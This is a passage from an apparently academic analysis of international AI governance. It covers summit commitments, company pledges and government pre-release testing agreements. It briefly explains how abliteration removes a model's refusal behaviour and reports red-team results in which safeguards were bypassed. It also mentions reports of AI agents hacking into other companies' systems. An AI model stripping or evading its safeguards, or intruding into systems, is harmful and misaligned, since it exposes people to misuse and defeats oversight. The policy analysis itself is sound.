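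Inspection looked promising by analogy with nuclear materials, which are scarce and emit detectable radiation. Software has neither property, and Castel and Castel were right to worry about this. But an engineer with a personal computer cannot train a frontier model, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips. Large data centres are therefore a plausible target for inspectors, and Cihon and colleagues had already mentioned large-scale computing hardware as something a central body might govern. The lone engineer becomes a greater danger once a developer has published a model's weights, because he can then adapt and misuse a system he could not have built. Inspectors who count chips can also learn how much computing power a company has, but rather little about what its newest model can do.

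The claim that only states can enforce rules is the hardest to dispute. Even the Bangladesh Accord's arbitration clause ultimately relied on national courts. Yet a state may choose not to enforce a rule even when it can. In January 2025, as Chesterman recounts, the Biden administration adopted controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips.

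Even if every step held, the conclusion would be too strong, because the steps establish only that binding control of AI needs states. It does not follow that a company's own promise is worthless, or that a government with no frontier developer at home should wait for the US government before asking for one. A company can promise today what its government may not require for years. Whether companies keep such promises is a factual question that could hardly be settled before they had made any to governments.

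### Early work on the power of companies

Some researchers were writing about companies well before 2023. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about cooperation between AI developers, and Clark and Hadfield wrote about "regulatory markets", which Maas and Villalobos class as an entirely new governance mechanism in *International AI Institutions* (2023).

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) treated large technology companies as powers alongside states. Its best example is from Australia, where the government proposed a law in February 2021 to make platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for the media content they distributed. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement.

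They also compared Alphabet, Google's parent company, with national economies. Its annual revenue of $183 billion would have ranked 54th among countries by GDP. The comparison overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only the value added within a country, while revenue also includes what a firm pays its suppliers. The Australian dispute is better evidence, because two companies bargained with a government over a proposed law, and one of them could threaten to remove a service that much of the population used every day.

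Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also imagined an AI arms race between a state and a multinational company, in which the competitors might neglect safety. They thought such a race was unlikely to lead directly to armed conflict. The scenario contradicts the assumption that states will build or control the decisive systems. But their remedy was regulation by states, and they pointed to the OECD's plan for a global minimum corporate tax rate, which governments would agree on and then impose on companies.

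The early proposals were state-centric in their choice of parties. The term is less fair to their view of companies, since Erdélyi and Goldsmith, and Cihon and his colleagues, all recognised that firms had knowledge and influence that governments lacked. A scholar can therefore reject the state-centric view of power and still think that only states should sign.

### How far the 2023 proposals moved

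ChatGPT's release in late 2022 prompted a rush of new treaty proposals, many of which still assumed that only states would sign. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty to halt dangerous AI development through a worldwide limit on computing power. They took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. They could also cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had backed the idea of an international AI organisation similar to the IAEA.

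The campaign group PauseAI wanted a treaty to set up an international AI safety agency, and Tolga Bilge proposed one that would create a commission on AI safety and cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews these plans, finds that people who want thresholds and regulations mainly look to treaties to enforce them. Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify jurisdictions, which again puts a state between the body and the firm.

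Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, moved further from the treaty model. One of their designs, the Frontier AI Collaborative, could be a public-private partnership to widen international access to advanced AI. Because such systems cost so much to develop, the Collaborative might contract with frontier developers for access to their technology, or fund new work. They suggested two health bodies as models: Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, and the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They also mentioned the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank and the authority that the Baruch Plan would have created.

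A developer that supplied the Collaborative would be a contract party, with specific duties and a payment in return. It might also get a say in decisions, as vaccine manufacturers have through seats on Gavi's board while selling it vaccines. Those seats bring in expertise but also create a plain conflict of interest. Ho and colleagues gave companies this role in spreading access to AI, but they envisaged a separate Governance Organization to set standards against misuse and accidents. They described its reach in terms of countries, particularly those "whose firms are on the frontier of AI development", so a firm would still answer to its government on those standards.

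In 2023, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to emergency response. They described the role of political consensus-building bodies as helping states agree with one another. They defined an institution as a formal intergovernmental organisation, a body or secretariat that serves a treaty, or an informal coalition of states such as the G7. A body with companies as full members would not meet this definition.

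Some of Maas and Villalobos's own examples fit poorly with that choice. They cite a study of past soft law by Gutierrez and colleagues, in which several of the more successful cases came from industry or from outside government. These included ICANN (the private organisation that coordinates internet names), a consortium of gene-synthesis companies, and policies at the chemical firms BASF and DuPont. Maas and Villalobos also describe a proposed scientific panel on information technology that would need to persuade companies to share data. They observe that many leading figures in the AI industry had taken up the idea of new international institutions.

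Maas and Villalobos acknowledged that new institutions would be hard to create. They noted that states increasingly preferred to extend existing rules and bodies, and that American policy was shifting from treaties to non-binding agreements. Both trends made room for texts that a company could sign, although Maas and Villalobos mentioned them to caution people designing new organisations for states.

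### Chesterman's criticism of Maas

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote both the 2020 article on centralisation and the 2023 review, published *Architectures of Global AI Governance* in 2025. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis. In a review of the book, Chesterman praised Maas for bringing together separate debates on civilian, military and advanced AI, and for showing that a patchwork of governance already exists. But he objected to the word "we", which he counted more than 400 times, arguing that Maas explains why "we" need global governance of AI but not why the states and companies that hold power would create it.

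Chesterman's sharpest criticism is that Maas's book passes over the greatest barrier to coordinated action, the shift of power from public to private hands, including control of computing and cloud services as well as the models themselves. Maas acknowledges a "strong private sector dynamic", but according to Chesterman he sees it mainly as a matter of how companies take part in institutions that belong to states. Maas discusses regulatory capture in only a couple of pages.

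Chesterman's best illustration is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states committed to ensuring by 2030 that their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but they only "called on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights and principles. The General Assembly's resolution on AI had also treated companies as addressees a few months earlier.

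Maas has some good answers to this criticism. Chesterman anticipates one, that the book is about the technology rather than the corporations developing it, and finds it inadequate. A more relevant answer is that Maas had considered companies in his other work. His earlier literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, lists AI labs and companies first among the key actors, ahead of governments, and examines the levers available to each actor. In 2020 he and his co-authors had already described how firms might favour one forum over another. Maas also says that his book offers tools for analysis and no definitive blueprint, so it is a little unfair to fault him for not saying who would carry one out.

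Chesterman's own evidence also supports Maas's focus on states. He cites American export controls on chips as proof that Washington can still restrict who gets the computing power to build frontier systems. If states can still compel companies, a book about international institutions has good reason to put states at the centre. The abandoned controls on model weights only partly weaken this defence. They show how much depends on who is in office, but the new administration that dropped them was also exercising state power.

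Chesterman is more persuasive about initiative, because an institution that only states can found has to wait for them to act. He reports that when UN members met in 2024 to discuss the matter, there was no appetite or money for anything ambitious. That ruled out, for the time being, the kind of agency he had proposed three years earlier. His review does not propose company signatures as a solution. He finds that the rules lack red lines against AI that humans could not control or contain, and enough transparency to trace an AI system's actions back to a person, a company or a state, but he leaves open who would have to agree to these additions.

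## Who promised what at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

Governments began asking companies for their agreement before scholars had settled who should sign. Documents from Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2026 name AI developers alongside governments, but the companies did something different each time. None of the three documents is a treaty or a contract, so the weight of a company's promise depends on who made the statement, how strong the verb is, and what happens if the company doesn't keep the promise.

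### Bletchley Park: the chair's account of a meeting

The leading AI companies did not sign an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release, contrary to many accounts. These accounts seem to merge two documents, one from each day of the summit.

The first summit produced the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it along with the European Union, but no company did. The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for the safety of their systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. The General Assembly's resolution a few months later also addressed companies in this way.

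A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is Britain's statement, as chair, on the session's outcome. It lists leaders from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU. It also lists "industry leaders" from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These ten names cover nine corporate groups, because Google and Google DeepMind are listed separately. China, which had agreed to the declaration a day earlier, is not listed.

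A chair's statement gives the host's account of what participants thought, without asking each of them to approve and sign a negotiated text. According to the chair, participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models, and "acknowledged" that developers are responsible for devising and carrying out safety tests and reducing the risks they find. Acknowledging a responsibility is a concession, but it doesn't specify what a company will do or when.

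Governments made nearly all the plans in the statement. They planned to build their own testing capacity and, where safe, share results with other countries where a model would be used. They also planned to work on best practices, staff exchanges, joint research and, "in due course", common standards. Britain went furthest, setting its new AI Safety Institute a first milestone of having an evaluation process ready for the models due out in 2024. The companies were included only in the closing sentences, where all participants expressed an ambition to put the outcomes into practice and said they would "look to" involve more countries.

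No company promised to hand over a model. The governments recognised their own "increasing role" in making sure, under their own laws, that models developed in their countries underwent outside evaluations before and after release. This resembles the earlier treaty proposals, in which each state oversees its own developers and the other states rely on what it tells them. The statement preserved a government's right to protect its citizens from a model developed elsewhere, but did not specify how the government would get access to that model.

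The common account is still understandable, because Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced at the end of the summit that governments and AI companies had reached a landmark agreement to work together on testing new models before release. The companies did not object to his listing them beside world leaders, which has some significance. But the only evidence that they agreed is Sunak's report, and a critic who later accused one of them of breaking its promise would struggle to identify the wording it had violated.

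### Seoul: sixteen companies undertake

Six months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by the companies themselves, published as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In it, the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with a list of voluntary commitments. The two governments acted as hosts and publishers and took on no duties in the document. On the same day, leaders of the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session, again with the EU, adopted a separate Seoul Declaration. The governments did not join the commitments, and agreeing to them did not make a company a party to the declaration.

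The original sixteen were more varied than the group at Bletchley Park. Eleven came from North America and Europe: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics joined from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu made its promise even though China's government was not a party to the leaders' declaration.

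The list had grown to twenty companies by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated it. The new companies were Nvidia and Magic from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. DeepSeek, which had surprised the industry with a powerful and cheap model a few weeks earlier, did not join.

The commitments are grouped under three outcomes. Five of the eight numbered paragraphs fall under Outcome 1, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also agreed to describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds, and what they would do if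 a model reached a threshold.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and then finds in testing that a new model can do this. The company adds safeguards, such as filters that block relevant answers and stronger protection against theft of the weights, and assesses the risk again. It may continue with the model if the remaining risk is below the threshold, but it has committed not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can bring the risk that low.

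That last clause is the strongest promise in any of the summit texts, because it could require a company to give up an entire product. It is also very hard to invoke against an unwilling company, which sets its own threshold and judges its own results. If the threshold is generous, the clause hardly constrains the company. The commitments allow a company to define thresholds in terms of a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, or its safeguards and the setting in which people use it, so two companies can measure different things and both comply.

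Governments have a small role in choosing the thresholds. A company should seek input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party. Through the second condition, an agreement between states can shape a company's policy without new legislation. Companies had little to align with in 2024, since no international agreement set a limit on dangerous AI capabilities. More than two dozen governments said at the end of the Seoul summit that they would work on thresholds for severe risks, but they did not agree on any at the summit.

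Outcome 2 is accountability within the company. The companies agreed to maintain internal governance and to assign roles and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders. Each company would publish how it was implementing the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It would share more detail privately with trusted actors, again including its home government as appropriate. It would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

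The companies' firmest commitment was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave the original signatories a little under nine months. Anyone could check online whether a company had published a document by then, but judging whether the document met the other commitments would take more work.

Separately, the companies affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as having people attack their models to find weaknesses, guarding unreleased weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they announced the change and gave reasons. This is sensible in a new field, but it means a company can publicly loosen its safety framework without breaking the commitments.

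The commitments set no penalty for companies that break them. The British and South Korean governments did not give themselves power to investigate a company, and the text contains no procedure for removing a company from the list.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Indian and foreign companies made a different set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments follow its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve their testing of models across languages and cultures. These aims were useful, particularly for countries whose languages the big developers had neglected, but the companies accepted no new limits on building or releasing dangerous models. Nine months later in Paris, governments and companies listed Seoul, but not New Delhi, among the earlier work they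 were building on.

### The Paris Call: one text for governments and companies

In Paris, heads of government and chief executives signed the same text and spoke in it as "we". The French presidency presented the declaration of 9 November 2026 as the first to bring together companies' commitments to an internationally coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color. That slightly overstates its novelty, since the Seoul commitments had already done much of this and the Paris signatories cited them by name. The joint signature was new for frontier AI, though governments and companies had signed together on cyberspace in 2018 and on extremist content in 2019.

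The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which assigns some duties to all signatories and others only to developers or policymakers. Together, policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover loss of control and misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test methods and stress-test results. The declaration sets no dates for these commitments.

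Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. They commit to that support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already works with outside evaluators may not have to change anything, and one that tests alone could argue that this is its existing practice. The declaration doesn't say who would decide whether an evaluation was appropriate.

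The promise on shutdown is more definite. Developers commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including training and use inside the company as well as the public product. Internal use matters because a model with internet access can do damage long before release. But the words "within their control" create a large exception for copies that other people run after a developer publishes the weights, and several signatories publish weights or host them for others.

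The firms committed only to having the means to shut down their systems. They did not define an event that would oblige a developer to shut a system down, or give anyone else the right to demand it. Some news reports overstated the promise. BetaKit, for example, wrote that the firms had committed to shutting down their systems when things go awry.

For open models, developers acknowledge the risk from removing safeguards, "including abliteration". Abliteration involves finding the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusals and editing the weights to suppress it, so the model answers requests it used to decline. Developers agree that it is important to deal with the problem while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not commit to a remedy. On internal governance, they recognise that companies need continuous risk management, real-time monitoring of new capabilities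 and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are "committed to working on" a clear structure with independent oversight, a commitment they could keep for years without completing that structure.

Policymakers accepted less than the developers. Their clearest commitment is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. A signatory government can open such a channel, but it would struggle to protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal by an American employer. Policymakers also "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including when the harm crosses borders. ABC Color reported this as a commitment to clarify liability, which again overstates the wording.

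In the most demanding sentence, all signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. Where a country has strict standards, companies have promised to follow rules that probably bound them already, and where it has none, they have nothing to comply with. The sentence also doesn't specify whether an American company answers to the authorities at home or to those of each country where it sells its model, which matters considerably because the United States is not a signatory.

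The signatories were most tentative about incidents. They recognised the value of stronger reporting on serious cyber incidents and losses of control, whether between companies, between governments, or from companies to governments. They also saw value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. A company that kept a serious incident to itself would be acting against the declaration's aims, but the text sets no reporting deadline and names no office to notify. As at Seoul, the signatories set no consequence for breach.

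The official lists of signatories differ. The Canadian list from the day of the meeting, which the Prime Minister of Canada described as still being updated, has six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government's list, published the next morning, has nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI and all the civil-society organisations, but both lists give 9 November as the signing date.

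The three extra governments may have signed after Ottawa posted its list. But the nine on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency, so a Dutch official might have copied the attendance list. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six countries and ten companies, though Global News had included Japan among the first endorsers. The six governments and nine companies on both official lists are safe to count, but the status of the other three governments and of Sakana AI is less certain.

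Even the wording varied between published versions. In the Dutch text and on the Élysée's page, the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version leaves verification out of that sentence. Verification is the part of AI agreements that governments find hardest, though the omission changes no one's duties. A treaty depositary would not let two versions of an agreed text circulate on the day of signature.

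According to every account, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, which had agreed to the Seoul commitments, are also missing from both official lists. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies appear on either list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese company signed in Paris, although three had joined at Seoul or soon afterwards.

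CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared risk limits. In September 2025 CeSIA had helped organise an international appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The leaders met in Paris seven weeks before that deadline. CeSIA's complaint is fair, because the declaration does not even repeat the Seoul commitment to withhold a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own thresholds. The five companies that had already made that promise did not withdraw it in Paris, but the others signed without making it.

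Some organisations concerned about AI risk supported the declaration. The civil-society groups on the Canadian list include LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation, and SaferAI, a French group that rates companies' risk management. Their support does not contradict CeSIA's criticism, since an organisation can welcome a first joint text and still think it weak.

### The White House Accord

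Google and Meta can hardly object to signing in principle, because both had signed a text with the American government six weeks earlier. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

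The accord fits on one page and has four layers of controls. Each company agrees to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Hacking was a pressing concern because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their agents had broken into other companies' systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

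The companies' language is quite firm. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes them as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires these measures. An outsider could check whether a company has created a board committee or hired an auditor, but could not check most of the Paris promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, however, that the signatories did not set up a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor, whose findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

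In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and the signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. If Congress did that, the companies would have drafted much of the rules before legislators saw them.

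The accord is a company commitment and a joint text, but it is not international. It involves only one government, and all six companies come from that government's country. Google promises nothing under it to other governments, such as Norway's or Japan's, even though people in those countries use its models. Those governments would have to hope that the same controls also protect foreign users. The accord is still relevant to international arrangements because it overlaps with them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluation in Washington and again, more cautiously, in Paris, so a single auditor might well satisfy both texts. Microsoft signed only in Paris, while Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only in Washington.

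### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, then led confidential discussions and published the result on 4 December. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, reports that the aim was to set out human values and limits against which people can judge their choices about AI, not to prescribe a regulatory system.

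*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, gives the headings of the ten principles. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and that power "carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". None of the headings names a company, a government or anyone else who must act, and nobody could use them to show that a company such as OpenAI had missed a deadline.

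It is also unclear how far the companies agreed. The New Statesman reports that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to the principles, and LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* likewise reports that leading firms including Nvidia "have agreed". An Associated Press report, in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, reports only that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "on hand" at Buckingham Palace as the foundation published the text. Attending a launch is a weaker commitment than signing, though people later confused the two in the case of the Bletchley Park statement.

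The executives spoke warmly of the principles' aims. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that companies like his had a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress", according to Gibson. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was more critical. The New Statesman reports that he said companies could not go on as if they got to decide what happens, and that governments should listen to developers' own warnings about existential risk. He was asking governments to act, and a charity's principles cannot compel them to do so.

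Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, attended the event at the palace. Earlier that week he had told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a separate global agreement on AI, which leaders of the G20 group of large economies would ratify at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, WSOC-TV reported. Britain was about to take over the group's presidency. The principles might supply some wording for those talks. But a G20 agreement would be among states and regional organisations, so it would again address companies without making them parties, unless the leaders let them sign.

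### The texts against the five tests

All of these texts can be described as "voluntary", so the five tests for whether a company is really a party to an arrangement distinguish them more clearly than that word does.

| Text | Own assent | Specific duties | Owed to the companies | Say in changes | Means of holding them to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Only in the chair's report | None | Nothing specific | No procedure | None |
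| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes: a safety framework by February 2025, and no model above the company's own thresholds | Nothing | Each company may revise its approach if it gives reasons | None beyond publicity |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Yes | Some: disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | No firm promise, but governments recognise the need for clearer liability law | No procedure | None beyond publicity |
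| White House Accord, 2026 | Yes | Yes: external auditor and board committee | Nothing | Through regular meetings on standards | Each company's own board and auditor |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Accounts differ | None | Nothing | No procedure | None |

Companies gave clearer agreement after Bletchley Park, but their duties did not become steadily stricter. The promise that could cost a company the most dates from 2024, and neither governments nor companies repeated it in Washington or Paris. The Paris Call and the White House Accord have stronger provisions on safeguards such as shutdown mechanisms and board committees, but weaker ones on the level of risk at which a company must stop.

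The column on what companies receive is nearly empty, which helps explain why the entries in the other columns are so mild. In Paris, the closest equivalent to the seabed miners' exclusive claim is the passage on liability, where policymakers link clearer rules to "legal certainty" for AI companies' economic development. A company might value that certainty highly, but the governments only recognised the need for it, and the United States, whose courts matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not sign.

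Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that agreed to all three of the Seoul, Washington and Paris texts. Each has therefore promised to withhold a model above its own thresholds, to hire an outside auditor and to maintain a means of shutting models down. Google and Meta have made the first two promises. The Paris Call is still open, so they and the American government could make the third at any time.

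## Testing agreements between developers and government institutes

Developers give governments access to their models through testing agreements, usually between one company and one government body. None of the summit texts provided this access. Most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, in which the two sides state what they intend to do without creating duties that a court would enforce. A memorandum gives officials a chance to find out what a model can do before its public release.

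### From access to release

The best-known agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* that the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024) described both memoranda as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

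A company normally lets evaluators send questions and tasks to the model through a private connection to its own servers, and seldom hands over the weights. A model can keep changing until shortly before launch, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one customers get.

Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards for national security tests, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model with ordinary safeguards will usually refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked once, but not whether the model could give accurate instructions to a user who gets past them.

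The institute generally chooses the tests, but the company has some influence because it decides which versions of its model to provide and how long the evaluators have. Since 2026 the American agreements have also supported testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons or computer intrusions. The developer may never see the questions used in these tests.

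The institutes share their test results with the developer as feedback. In 2024, the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2026, evaluators from across the American government could take part in the tests and give feedback through a task force on AI and national security.

NIST reported in May 2026 that the American body had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It has published findings on only some of these, and neither announcement included a promise to publish any.

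A bad result does not automatically delay a release. Suppose evaluators discover two days before a launch that a model can break into the control systems of a power grid. They can tell the company, which can then repair the model, postpone the launch, or go ahead unless its own safety framework rules that out. A government might use a power from outside the testing agreement to stop the release, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026.

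Government testing can improve a product. In 2025 OpenAI reported that American government evaluators had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A company can accept a one-day repair much more easily than a delay of several months.

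### Britain's slow start

Britain set up its institute before it had any published agreement with a developer. The British government's press release at the end of the Bletchley Park summit, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes Sunak as saying that the companies should not "mark their own homework". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the new institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither committed to supplying a particular model.

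In April 2024 Politico reported that this access was slow to come. According to its sources, OpenAI and Meta were preparing new models but had not let the British institute test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a pre-release test by the institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in each country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The British government said testing was already under way but did not name the models.

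The report was good evidence of delay but weaker evidence of broken promises, because the chair's statement at Bletchley Park had set no date and no company had signed it. Clark's objection was also partly practical, because a government team needs secure access, suitable tests and enough time, and the new institute was still putting these in place. Clegg's objection is harder to answer because it gets stronger each time another government opens an institute.

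Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, about two months after the Politico report. The institute then shared its results with the American institute. In May, the British institute had published its first findings, on five models that were already public. It found that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five, but it identified the models only by colours, so readers could not tell which companies had made them.

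The British government later published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Both are non-binding and cover much besides safety, including the use of AI in public services. They mention cooperation with the institute but do not set out a procedure for testing models.

### Joint tests in late 2024

The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 that committed their institutes to work together on testing. That November, the institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation of a model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up.

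American evaluators used publicly known methods to get around the safeguards, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. Anthropic had already been selling the model for four weeks when the institutes published this result. This shows that a model could go on sale with a known weakness while a testing agreement was in force. It does not prove that the release was reckless, because the result was fairly typical of models at the time and the evaluators had tested only the safeguards built into the model itself.

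A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models tested. The institutes described their findings as preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether the model was safe.

These exercises probably helped the institutes more than they restrained the companies. Two teams with different tests can catch each other's mistakes, and a small team can test more with a partner. The companies also benefited, since one round of joint testing is less trouble than two separate ones, which partly answers Clegg.

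### New terms in Washington

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation imposed under the guise of national security, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre kept testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons.

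Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so five developers were giving it early access to their models. Tom's Hardware described these five as all the major American laboratories, though they did not include Meta. Anthropic kept its agreement while fighting other parts of the government in two lawsuits. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to relax its limits on using its models in autonomous weapons.

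The 2024 and 2026 announcements describe different purposes. In 2024, NIST presented safety as the basis of innovation and named the British institute as a partner in giving feedback. The 2026 announcement emphasised national security and "the state of international AI competition", and mentioned no foreign partner.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 then created a separate route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in this order:

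1. Officials measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified set of tests.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether the results make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which can then use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

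The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that is dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking might not be covered. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement for government approval before release.

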